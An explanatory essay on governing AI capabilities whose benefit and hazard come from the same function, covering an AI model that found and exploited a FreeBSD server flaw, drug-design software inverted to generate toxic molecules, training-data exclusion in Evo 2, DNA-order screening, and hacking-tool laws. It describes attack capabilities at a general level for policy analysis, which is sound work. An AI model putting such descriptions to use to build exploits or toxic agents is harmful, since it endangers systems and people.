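# Governing AI capabilities whose benefit and hazard come from the same function

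## When the useful function is also the dangerous one

A dual-use capability can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Artificial intelligence has many such capabilities, and developers can often remove the hazard and keep the benefit, but not when both come from the same function. The leading example is the ability of AI models to break into software. Companies, courts and governments have tried to govern such capabilities with rules based on the tool, the request, the user or the purpose.

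*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that shows the difficulty. In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, the source code of FreeBSD, an operating system for servers, and asked it to find a security flaw. FreeBSD's file-sharing server copies part of an incoming message into a space with room for 96 bytes, but its only length check allows about 400. The excess spills into neighbouring memory and can change what the processor does next. With no help after the first request, the model found this mistake, which everyone had overlooked for 17 years, and wrote a program that uses it to take complete control of the server from anywhere on the internet.

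A *vulnerability* is a weakness in software that someone can abuse, and an *exploit* is working code that abuses it. Epoch AI, a research group, warns against conflating the two, since finding a weakness and turning it into an attack are different skills.

The exploit is useful to defenders too, though less obviously than to intruders. Anyone reading the FreeBSD code would have expected a standard protection, a guard value that reveals when memory has overflowed, to stop the attack. But the compiler had left the guard out because of how a programmer had declared one variable. Carlini and colleagues noticed this only because the model tried the attack and it worked. They had asked for exploits so that they could report the worst flaws first, which matters when a model finds thousands of flaws and a few volunteers have to fix them.

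The same point applies to the profession of *penetration testing*, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A tester's exploit can be byte-for-byte identical to a criminal's. Inspecting the code will not reveal whether the attack is authorized, because the permission is in a contract.

### A test for inseparability

The term "dual use" is older than AI. *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) traces it to export control and distinguishes four current meanings. Newspapers apply it to well-meant research that could lead to disaster in the wrong hands. In much of the technical literature, it means anything with both civilian and military uses. European Union law (Regulation 2021/821) builds on that meaning and adds items that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Moral philosophers use it for anything that people can turn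 to a good or a bad purpose. This last meaning is the closest to the one used here, but it is very wide. Hähnel points out that a list of everything with some potential for harm could include knives and computers.

An *inseparable capability* is a dual-use capability whose benefit and hazard come from the same function, so that weakening one weakens the other. The test is whether anyone can lower the hazard without lowering the benefit by changing the capability itself, for example by using different training data or limiting what the model will produce. Checking who the users are doesn't change the capability, so it may reduce the hazard even when the capability is inseparable.

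Nobody needs a chatbot's false medical claims, so a developer who reduces them makes the product both safer and better. Developers can also make image generators safer with little loss of usefulness, at least for some harms. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) note in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL-E 2. Someone who wants a picture of a harbour loses little from that filtering.

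According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits emerged from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and Anthropic did not train the model specifically for it. They report that the gains that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) similarly says that defensive and offensive work often draw on the same knowledge, and that no system can guarantee to prevent all misuse without severely hurting defence. Both companies sell these models, so they have a commercial reason to say that the hazard is inseparable from the benefit. The FreeBSD case is better evidence than their general statements because it shows why the defender needed the dangerous output.

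Still, the answer can change with the level of capability. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, was good at finding and fixing flaws but nearly useless at exploiting them. It produced a working exploit for vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. For a short while, defenders had a model that offered much of the benefit with little of the hazard, though nobody had designed it that way.

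Anthropic has since tried to create some of that separation deliberately. ITPro, a technology news site, quotes the company as saying that it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training a later model, Opus 4.7. The company described that model's cyber skills as less advanced than those of Mythos. To show that the skills are separable, the model would have to get worse at exploiting vulnerabilities while remaining about as good at patching them, so a lower overall score would not be enough.

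Many cases are mixed, including cybersecurity when examined closely. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) divides each of 430 hacking tasks into three stages. Security analysis explains a flaw. A proof of concept shows that someone can trigger it, such as by crashing the program. An exploit gets the attacker something, such as control of the machine. Because the middle stage covers a wide range, three security experts graded each proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher grades meaning that less work remained before an attack. The researchers then gave proofs of concept to two AI models and asked for exploits. A DeepSeek model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks when given the highest-graded proofs of concept, compared with 15 without them. Usefulness to an attacker jumped between grades 2 and 3.

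So a developer could allow explanations and harmless crashes, refuse the rest, and remove much of the hazard while keeping much of the benefit. But it would lose the proof that an attack works, which the FreeBSD researchers needed, because the benefit and the hazard can't be separated near the top of the scale.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gives the example of removing a model's knowledge of virology, which might frustrate a bioterrorist but may also hinder students and disease researchers. Drug-design software raises the same problem, since a program that predicts toxicity can help a chemist avoid poisons or find them.

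### Function, purpose and intent

A rule can apply to a tool's *function* (what it does), an activity's *purpose* (what it is for), or a user's *intent* (what that person means to do with the tool), so the three should be kept distinct. A model that writes exploits has the same function whoever uses it. It can be used for penetration testing, which has a defensive purpose, or for extortion, which has a criminal one. A user's intent can differ from both the function and the purpose. For example, a tester on a legitimate contract may intend to withhold the best flaw they find and sell it.

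Hähnel describes three schools of thought on what makes something dual-use. Determinists think it depends on the thing's properties. Intentionalists think it depends on a person's aims, so almost any object can qualify. Social contextualists look at the relations between the people who make, exchange and use the thing. Hähnel sides with the third group but keeps something from the other two, arguing that a thing becomes dual-use when it is disposed to produce both good and bad effects and someone intends to misuse it. One of Hähnel's examples is a laser that detects toxic industrial hazards in peacetime and chemical weapons in war, so its function stays the same while the purpose of using it changes with the setting.

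A rule can be based on function, purpose or intent, and each requires the rule-writer to know something different. Function is the easiest to observe, since one can test a tool or put it on a list. Judging purpose takes some knowledge of the context, and intent is mostly hidden. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a user who asks a chatbot for the most effective ways to hack a certain network. The user might be a criminal or one of the network's own security staff, and the company that runs the chatbot often lacks the context to tell which.

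### Which side gains more

When a capability's benefit and hazard come from the same function, whether it does more good than harm depends partly on the *offence-defence balance*, which is whether a change in technology helps attackers or defenders more. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the balance in cybersecurity as unclear and gives a reason on each side. An attacker may need only one critical flaw, while a defender can guarantee security only by finding and patching them all. But an attack usually takes several steps, and the defender has a chance to notice each one.

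Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win in the long run, and cite the history of fuzzers, which are programs that feed software random input until it crashes. When fuzzers appeared, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzing is now a standard part of securing important software. Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, are more pessimistic about the starting position, because exploiting an existing weakness generally takes less coordination than defending everything. They add that one AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another, so a general judgement about AI and security is probably too coarse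 to guide a decision about a particular model.

### A small decision model

Hypothetical numbers can show what a restriction has to achieve. Suppose full access to a model brings a benefit of 100 and a harm of 60, for a net benefit of 40. A ban brings neither. A gate is any rule that allows some uses and blocks others. If it keeps 80% of the good use and 30% of the bad, the net benefit is 80 − 18 = 62, which is higher than under full access or a ban.

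Some blocked attackers may switch to another tool that does the same job, which is called *substitution*. If 80% of those blocked do so, bad use rises back to 86% of its old level (the 30% that passed the gate, plus 80% of the other 70%). The harm is then 51.6 and the net is 28.4, which is worse than having no gate.

| Policy | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100 | 60 | 40 |
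| Ban, no substitution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate, no substitution | 80 | 18 | 62 |
| Gate, 80% of blocked attackers substitute | 80 | 51.6 | 28.4 |
| Ban, 80% of attackers substitute | 0 | 48 | −48 |

If *s* is the share of blocked attackers who switch to a substitute, the gate's net value is 62 − 42*s*. The gate loses 20 units of benefit regardless of *s*, but the harm it prevents falls from 42 units as more attackers switch. When *s* exceeds 22/42, or about 52%, the gate is worth less than full access, which has a value of 40.

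Anderljung and Hazell proposed an earlier form of this calculation, called the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They multiply two ratios. The first is the harm of all misuse divided by the value of all use, here 60/100, or 0.6. The second, which measures how well a restriction is targeted, is the share of bad use it stops divided by the share of good use it stops, here 70/20, or 3.5. The product is 2.1, and anything above 1 means that the restriction prevents more harm than benefit. Substitution multiplies the product by 1 − *s*, so it falls to 1 at the same 52%. Anderljung and Hazell expect restrictions on capabilities to be blunt in general, and would reserve them for cases where the harm is large, later remedies are too weak and a well-targeted restriction exists.

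The value of *s* depends a good deal on *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision. Saebo and colleagues tested three of them on 1,290 requests each, and none refused more than ten. On the risky requests, the three produced working results about 60% of the time. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that some open-source models were already finding bugs at a level similar to Mythos, although finding bugs is only half of the FreeBSD task. OpenAI expects that advanced cyber capability will almost certainly become available worldwide. This evidence makes substitution easy to believe in, but it does not give a percentage, because it does not show how many blocked attackers will find a substitute, run it and get the same results.

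The model also omits factors that could reverse its conclusion. One is that defenders can switch tools too. If a share *d* of blocked defenders find an equally good tool, the gate beats full access whenever 42(1 − *s*) is greater than 20(1 − *d*). If both groups switch at the same rate, the gate is better at any rate below 100%. At 80% for both, its net value is 44.4. The gate does worse than full access only if attackers switch more readily than defenders.

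Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a fuller model of that comparison, in which each group waits a random period before obtaining a substitute. Restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access over defenders exactly when they acquire substitutes at a higher rate. Even then, releasing the AI model may be the worse choice, since it also gives access to opportunists who would never have found a substitute. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and controlled access was the best option in 18.3% of them. That figure fell to 7.7% with narrower ranges for the assumptions and rose to 32.3% with wider ones, so it reflects the assumptions more than real-world conditions.

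A gate still offers protection until a substitute arrives. Commey cites July 2026 tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which the leading open-weight systems performed about as well as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. A gate might give defenders about that much time, which helps them only if they use it to make repairs.

The last simplification may be the most serious. The arithmetic treats harm as proportional to bad use, but a few attacks may do most of the damage. Suppose that 10% of attackers cause 90% of the harm, and that these skilled attackers always find a substitute while the others never do. Only one blocked attacker in ten then switches tools, far below the 52% threshold, yet the gate's net value drops to 24.2. If instead the dangerous tenth never find a substitute and everyone else does, nine in ten switch and the gate is still worth 57.8.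 The 52% threshold therefore applies to the share of harm caused by attackers who switch, and counting those attackers instead could mislead badly in either direction.

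## Drug-design software that could also design poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a private company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 a Swiss arms-control conference, Spiez CONVERGENCE, invited the company to speak about how someone might misuse such software. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes the company's scientists as saying that the thought had never struck them.

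The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and normally penalizes those it predicts will be toxic. For the talk, the chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, made it reward them instead and left it running overnight. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, it produced 40,000 molecules in under six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included known chemical weapons and many new substances the software predicted would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Urbina said the process was no different from the company's usual work.

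Ekins and Urbina wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program. They did not narrow the list down by computer or test anything on it. They published the result in 2022 as *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, written with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against such weapons. The paper leaves out the operational details.

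### Why the software works in both directions

Drug designers want software that can predict toxicity, because a molecule that acts against a disease is no use as a drug if it also poisons the patient. Suppose a program ranks a thousand candidates from the safest to the most toxic. A chemist would start at the safe end, and someone who wants a poison would start at the other. A more accurate ranking helps both of them. If the program wrongly ranks a poison as safe, the person seeking poisons is likely to miss it and the chemist may pursue it as a drug. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* makes the point about generative design methods in general, calling them "indifferent to the sign of the objective they optimise".

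Medicines and poisons can also act on the same part of the body. Before the experiment, the company had used MegaSyn to look for medicines with the same biological target as a nerve agent. A filter that blocked that whole area of chemistry would have blocked the medicines too.

Still, a chemist and a poisoner need somewhat different things from the software. A chemist mostly wants to know whether a molecule is too toxic to pursue, and has little use for a ranking of those that are. Ekins has suggested using this difference to limit misuse. Users would reach the software only through a server, which could return molecules with low predicted toxicity and cap the number that each person generates. That would partly separate the beneficial use from the hazardous one, but only while the maker keeps the software on its own machines. However, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that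 most biological AI tools are open-weight, which makes it hard to restrict harmful uses without hampering legitimate research.

### What the experiment did not show

Nobody made any of the 40,000 molecules, so nobody knows how many are as toxic as the software predicted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes only that the study showed how easily someone could redirect the software and how much such a search would turn up. The known weapons on the list suggest that the search was moving toward toxic molecules. The new molecules are harder to judge, especially those with the highest predicted toxicity, because selecting for high predictions tends to pick out molecules whose toxicity the software overestimates.

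Turning a design into a weapon is also difficult. *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* quotes an expert, Margaret Kosal, who says that making a candidate molecule and handling it safely takes sophisticated chemistry and engineering. That is difficult for known chemicals and harder for new ones, whose properties nobody has studied. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), who work at the institutions that run the Swiss conference, add in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that older chemical weapons would be easier to make than newly designed ones. They still describe the experiment as a wake-up call.

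So the software probably eased a step that was not holding many attackers back. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation could be premature until someone shows that the technology would readily help to develop a weapon. Elana Fertig, a computational scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up a weapons programme. The two views are compatible if the software mainly helps a group, such as a state, that already has the chemists and the laboratories.

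International law already covers the new molecules. The treaties do not rely only on lists of banned substances, which cannot include a molecule nobody has described. Brackmann and colleagues point out that a newly designed chemical still counts as a chemical weapon if someone uses it as one. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to hold biological agents and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because these rules depend on purpose, they allow drug research. Enforcing them requires finding out what a laboratory is for, and the biological treaty has no system for verifying that.

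### Leaving hazardous material out of training

Developers could try to prevent the problem earlier by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. This would not work for a toxicity predictor, because it needs examples of toxic molecules to warn chemists about them. The approach is more promising for a broad model that people mostly use for other purposes.

Evo 2 is a model of that kind. Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, built it with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities, and described it in *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). Evo 2 learned from 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code from more than 128,000 genomes. By learning to predict the next letter in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word, it picks up patterns that indicate which mutations are likely to matter. In tests on BRCA1, a gene associated with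 breast cancer, it was over 90% accurate at telling harmless variants from potentially harmful ones. The developers released the parameters, code and training data for anyone to download.

According to Arc Institute, Evo 2's training data excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) specifies that the excluded pathogens were viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. The data still included viruses that infect bacteria.

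Brixi and colleagues checked the effect in three ways. The model was poor at predicting the genetic sequences of the excluded viruses. Its scores did not correlate with measurements of how mutations affect proteins from human viruses. When testers tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were effectively random.

The developers count this as a success, and a cancer geneticist has little reason to disagree. A virologist would see the missing correlation as a loss, because Evo 2 cannot help someone designing a vaccine or tracking a new variant predict what a mutation does to a viral protein. The same measurement shows that the model is both safer and less useful. Within virology, the exclusion removed the benefit along with the hazard in order to protect the model's usefulness elsewhere. It was also broader than the danger to people required, because the excluded group includes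 viruses that infect crops and livestock.

Some virologists have built their own models. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* introduces LucaVirus and says that technical and biosafety challenges have both limited the use of general models, including the Evo series, in virology. Viruses evolve fast and differ greatly from one another, so the exclusion of viral data from training is probably only part of the reason. *Protein Set Transformer* presents another viral model, whose developers considered the ethical implications and kept the viral data. They judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in their training set infect humans.

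*Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* offers a different defence of training on human pathogens. The developers say its models are much less risky than a generator such as Evo because they analyse sequences and do not write new ones. But a model that only analyses sequences can still have a capability whose benefit and hazard are inseparable. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, cite an expert ranking of the most worrying capabilities that highlights predicting which species a virus can infect and which mutations let it escape the immune system. Public-health agencies want the same predictions so they can prepare.

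Exclusion also has to last after release, when the developer no longer controls the model. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task may get around their precaution. Hanke and colleagues' review of later research supports this warning, finding that leaving out viral sequences makes a model worse at virus-related tasks and that adding pathogen data makes it better at them again. Exclusion limits what a person can do with the model as released, but it is a much weaker barrier to someone with the right data and the skill to use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists methods for durably removing dangerous knowledge from open models as a research priority, along with tests of whether anyone can easily put it back, which suggests that nobody yet has a reliable method.

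Restricting the data could make exclusion harder to undo. Hanke and colleagues describe a proposal, Biosecurity Data Levels, that sorts datasets into five tiers by how much they could help a model acquire dangerous abilities, with stricter access rules for each higher tier. Approved virologists could still train models on the restricted data, so their research could continue. But the scheme can do little about sequences that are already public. It may also be hard to decide which data to restrict. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) suggests that large collections of genomes from unregulated organisms could also add to a model's advanced abilities. Evo 2's near-random results are evidence against much spillover of this kind, at least in that model.

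Even if one developer excludes data from training, others may not. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological AI models, fewer than 1.5% of which had any safeguards against misuse. Most such models pose no substantial risk, so the figure is less worrying than it sounds. To find the few that do, Hanke and colleagues propose reviewing models before training if they are likely to have a worrying capability or will learn from sensitive data. They think this is practical in biology because developers build many of these models for a single purpose they know in advance. The abilities of general-purpose AI are harder to foresee.

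### Checking what people order

A genetic sequence on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, and many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies. These companies can screen orders by comparing each one with sequences known to be dangerous and asking questions when they find a match.

DNA synthesis is itself an inseparable capability. Brackmann and colleagues note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, drug companies could start work on vaccines as soon as the virus's genetic sequence was public, without waiting for a sample. Within 33 days, researchers in Switzerland had reconstructed the virus to study it. Making synthesis worse would have slowed this work. Screening checks what customers order without making synthesis any worse.

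The check also doesn't restrict the design software. A virologist can use the best available model, with only a delay for the check and some trouble over false alarms. The check applies whichever model the customer used, so an attacker gains nothing by switching from a restricted model to an open one.

However, an attacker can switch suppliers. Suppose screening stops 90% of dangerous orders, but 30% of the customers it stops find a supplier that does not screen. Then 37% of dangerous orders succeed (the 10% that screening missed, plus 30% of the other 90%). Perfect detection would lower this only to 30%, while closing off the suppliers that do not screen would lower it to 10%. This is a reason to want the common global standard for screening that Trump and colleagues endorse.

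In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI design tools could also weaken screening software. The tools can redesign a protein so that it is meant to do the same job but has a different genetic sequence, which a program that searches for familiar sequences may miss. According to Hanke and colleagues, the software's makers were able to patch it, and the redesigned proteins did not work well enough in laboratory tests. This is reassuring about the proteins designed at that time, but better tools could produce ones that work.

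This kind of control was much weaker for chemicals at the time of the MegaSyn experiment. Ekins, Urbina and their co-authors wrote that many companies would synthesize molecules to order, with "few if any checks" to stop someone from obtaining a new and extremely toxic one. Their proposals dealt mostly with the software and its users. They wanted controlled access to models, better ethical training for scientists and a hotline for reporting misuse.

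### How biology compares with software security

The repair of the screening software followed a pattern familiar in computer security. Researchers used AI to find a weakness, and the people responsible for the defence heard about it early and fixed it before it could do much damage. Trump and colleagues want to make this routine by giving defenders access to new biological models before their general release. They note that software security has established procedures for sorting, disclosing and patching flaws. Biology has only fragments of these procedures, and no agreed one for handling a danger that an AI model discovers.

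Biological repairs are usually slower than software repairs. A programmer can sometimes fix a flaw within hours and send the correction to every user online. Trump and colleagues say that just assessing a biological risk from a model may take weeks or months. Defenders may then need to manufacture and deliver a new diagnostic test or vaccine. They therefore consider 30 days of early access useful for software but a poor guide for biology. They would end the waiting period when defenders finish a specific task, such as updating screening, rather than on a fixed date.

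Biology's defenders are also more scattered. Researchers who find a flaw in FreeBSD know which project to tell, but no single organization maintains the world's defences against disease. The people who would have to respond work in universities, hospitals, public-health laboratories, DNA companies and international surveillance networks. Trump and colleagues warn that developers who give early access only to a small circle of firms and national partners will miss much of the expertise they need. But the model could leak from any group that has access, so the choice between wide preparation and tight control is harder in biology.

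A biological or chemical attack can be stopped at more points before it happens than a software attack can. The FreeBSD exploit was a finished attack, but someone with the design for a poison or a virus still needs materials, equipment and skill. Trump and colleagues point out that biological oversight has long relied on things that institutions can see, such as grant proposals, laboratory protocols, shipments and orders for DNA. After a biological or chemical attack, however, there are fewer quick remedies than in software. If a society leaves design tools fairly open because it relies on these earlier checks, it has to be sure that the checks work.

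Automation could make some of the checks less effective. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI agents can now operate biological design tools and laboratory equipment. Hanke and colleagues worry about automated laboratories that design something, build it, test it and feed the results into the next attempt. If machines supply the practical skill that most would-be attackers lack, design will matter more than it did in 2022, though attackers will still have to get materials from someone.

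## Laws on hacking tools before AI

A working exploit is ready to use in an attack, so governments tried to control hacking tools themselves long before AI could write them. They used criminal laws and export controls. The criminal laws punish people who make or supply a tool for use in a crime, so a court has to judge intent. Export controls require a licence to send software with specified functions abroad, whatever the exporter intends to do with it.

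### Tools made primarily for crime

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which countries began signing in 2001, is the model for many national laws. Article 6 requires members to punish anyone who makes, sells, imports, distributes or obtains a program "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into computers, intercepting data or sabotaging systems. It also covers keeping such a program in order to use it for one of those crimes. The Council of Europe, which drew up the treaty, explains in its official commentary that criminals need these tools and that a black market could emerge to supply them. The ban was meant to stop that trade before any break-in happened.

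The drafters chose the word "primarily" as a compromise between covering only tools made exclusively for crime and covering every tool. They thought prosecutors would rarely be able to prove that a tool was made exclusively for crime, but if the article covered every tool, only intent would separate a crime from ordinary work. The chosen wording makes coverage depend on the tool's design, and the Council of Europe expects it to exclude most dual-use programs. The article also requires that the person directly intend someone to use the tool for a crime, and it does not apply to tools for the authorised testing or protection of a computer.

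Suppose a bank hires a penetration tester to attack its network. The tester scans it with nmap, a free program that gathers information about the computers on a network. They download a malicious program from a criminal forum to see whether the bank's defences would stop it. They write a new exploit for a flaw in the bank's software. Months later, after the software's maker has fixed the flaw, they publish the exploit so that other companies can test their systems.

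This tester does fairly well under Article 6. Nmap was not designed primarily for crime. The malicious program probably was, but the tester has the bank's permission and no criminal intent. The published exploit is harder to classify because its design does not show whether it is "primarily" for crime, though the requirement of direct intent still protects a tester who wants only defenders to use it. But the treaty binds countries, not individuals, and countries changed the wording when they wrote their own laws.

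### The British version: what the supplier believes

In the UK, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act applies to any "article", including any program or data. It has no "primarily" test, so it covers nmap as well as viruses. The offence depends on the person's state of mind. It is a crime to make or supply an article intending that someone use it for computer misuse, to obtain one for that reason, or to supply one "believing that it is likely" to be used that way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

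The bank's tester can scan, download and write exploits without much worry, because they intend to do lawful work. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance confirms that possessing hacking tools is not in itself an offence. But a tester who accesses a computer that the contract does not mention may be committing unauthorised access. The guidance cites a House of Lords ruling that an employee is guilty of this only if the employer clearly defined the limits of the employee's authority. A contractor would be wise to get those limits in writing too.

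Publishing the exploit is riskier, because the tester may well believe that a stranger will misuse it. Suppose 1,000 people download it, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of using it for a crime. Any particular copy is very unlikely to be misused, but the chance that at least one will be is about 63%. The Act does not define "likely" or specify which of these probabilities matters.

The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to look at what the tool does and how carefully the supplier considered who would use it. Sending it to a closed list of vetted professionals looks better than posting it openly, and a supplier's mere suspicion that someone will misuse it is not enough for guilt. Prosecutors should also ask whether the tool is widely used for legitimate purposes and has a substantial user base. A new exploit has no users on the day the tester publishes it, and a commenter on Light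 Blue Touchpaper's *Hacking tool guidance finally appears*, a post about the first version of the guidance, objected that asking about existing users seems bad for innovative tools.

The guidance also asks prosecutors to consider whether someone developed the article "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of committing an offence. This wording combines two different tests, since a tool made primarily for crime may also have a lawful purpose. The drafters of the Budapest Convention had rejected a test of exclusive criminal design as too hard to prove. Prosecutors can read the wording in a tester's favour, but a tester cannot be sure that they will. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform of the Act, argued in *Updated prosecutorial guidance 'does not provide certainty'* (2020) that only a change in the law would give researchers the comfort they need.

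The practical risk of conviction may be small. The Crown Prosecution Service gives the example of a young man who pleaded guilty under section 3A, but he had also attacked the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and the Kent Police. His case is very different from that of a tester who publishes an exploit for a flaw that has a fix.

### The German version: what the developer intended

Germany's section 202c, in force since August 2007, makes it a crime to prepare data espionage or interception by making, obtaining or distributing a program "whose purpose" is to commit such an offence. The government first explained that crime need only be one of the program's purposes. Parliament's legal committee then said that the section should follow the Budapest Convention and so reach only programs made primarily for crime, but the text stayed the same.

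Three people challenged the law before the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG): a manager of a penetration-testing company, a professor who gave students security tools, and a person who had nmap on a Linux computer. The Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, told the court that a program's purpose always depends on the situation in which someone uses it. It also argued that the law would do little to keep malicious software from criminals, who could get it from the internet and abroad.

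In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the BVerfG declined to hear the complaints because it found that the law did not apply to what the three complainants had described. Its reasoning still gave them much of the reassurance they wanted. The court held that a program does not have crime as its purpose merely because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. The developer must have written or modified the program in order to commit the offences, and there must be outward evidence of that intention, which might be in the program itself or in advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. Dual-use tools such as nmap are therefore outside the section.

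The law can still cover malicious programs from criminal forums. But the court added that a tester may obtain them and pass them to colleagues for tests that the system's owner has approved. This holds even if other visitors to the forum are suspected criminals. The court advised testers to keep thorough records of their procedures and the client's permission.

The bank's tester is in a somewhat different position in Germany than in Britain. If they publish an exploit that they wrote for legitimate testing, they have a good argument that it is not a criminal program, however many strangers download it. They can't make that argument if they repost the malicious program they found on the forum. The BVerfG assumed, as is common among German legal scholars, that it is enough for a person to expect that a crime may happen and accept it, even if they don't want it to. This is a lower standard than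 the direct intent in the Budapest Convention. The court thought that posting a program freely online would readily suggest such acceptance.

This leaves some doubt even about the tester's own exploit. The court left the criminal courts to decide what counts as outward evidence of a developer's intention, which an exploit's code may not reveal. The professor knew that a few students had misused the tools, and had warned them that this was illegal. The court also did not decide whether continuing to hand out the tools meant accepting the misuse.

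A general-purpose AI model that can write exploits would probably pass both the Budapest and German tests, because its developer did not design it primarily for crime. The British test is riskier for a supplier. AI companies know that criminals use their models, because they publish reports about it; *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reviews these reports. It is uncertain whether this general knowledge amounts to believing that a particular piece of code is likely to be used in a crime.

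### Researchers without a contract

The tester had the bank's permission, but outsiders also find flaws without being hired to look for them. Their main legal problem is usually the offence of unauthorised access, because checking whether a stranger's system is vulnerable can mean getting into it, and good motives do not make that access authorised.

Germany's justice ministry drafted a law to separate acceptable security research from crime and to raise the penalties for serious attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure (BMJ, 2024). According to heise's *The new cybercriminal law*, the draft deliberately left section 202c unchanged. That section punishes only preparation for an offence, so protecting researchers from the access offence would also protect their preparations.

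The draft did not become law before the government changed. The industry association Bitkom urged the new government to take up the reform again in *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (2025), and its entry in the parliamentary lobbying register was still current in June 2026. In August, the German computing society wrote that the law still prevented outsiders from reporting flaws responsibly (Gesellschaft für Informatik, 2026). The society also complained in *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (2026), 17 years after the Constitutional Court had tried to reassure researchers, that section 202c makes it hard for them to prove that their work is legitimate. Some of their fear may come from misunderstanding the law, which heise found to be common among researchers, but the law still discourages them.

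The UK has made more political progress, though researchers were still waiting for a legal defence in spring 2026. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK '26* (2026) reported that the government had committed to reform in December 2025. *Computer Misuse Act reform is overdue*, by the peer Chris Holmes, describes how members of the House of Lords also tried to add a defence for researchers to the Crime and Policing Bill. In May 2026, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, included the reform in a National Security Bill. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* quotes the government's promise to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals". A National Security (State Threats) Bill followed on 9 June, but Mondaq's *The National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026) describes it as a law about organizations linked to foreign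 powers and mentions no defence for security research.

Some other countries have gone further, including Portugal, which changed its law in 2025 to protect good-faith research even without the owner's explicit permission. Researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities, must report them immediately and must not install malware or knock systems offline. They have ten days after the flaw is resolved to delete any data they obtained. A court can check whether a researcher met these conditions, so it largely avoids having to guess at intent.

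The US has protected security researchers through a policy for prosecutors. *Hacking the CFAA* (Bradbury, 2022) reports that the Justice Department announced in May 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing that avoids harm and produces information used mainly to improve security. But the underlying statute is unchanged, so a later administration could withdraw the policy without asking Congress.

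Nobody seems to have measured how much useful research these laws prevent. Computer Weekly reports that police came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a Belfast security consultant, after investigators wrongly linked his research to the 2017 WannaCry attack. CyberUp, a campaign group, estimates that reform could increase the size of the British security industry by up to 20%, but it is hard to see how a legal defence alone would have so large an effect. The group's international comparison lists Germany among the countries that already protect researchers, but the German computing society disputes this.

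### Cobalt Strike and its pirated copies

Cobalt Strike, first released in 2012, is a commercial product for penetration testers, and its maker has tried to keep this dangerous tool from people who would misuse it. After a tester gets into a computer, they install a small program called Beacon, which regularly contacts the tester's server and carries out commands. The tester's client can then find out whether its security staff would notice an intruder who is already inside.

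Fortra, which owns the hacking tool Cobalt Strike, vets customers before selling them a licence. Criminals got hold of older copies anyway, removed the licence checks and passed the copies around. By 2023, Microsoft had linked ransomware associated with these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries. Vetting may have kept many criminals from buying the tool, but Fortra could not recall copies that had leaked. AI companies that vet their users can cut off access later, provided the model stays on their own servers.

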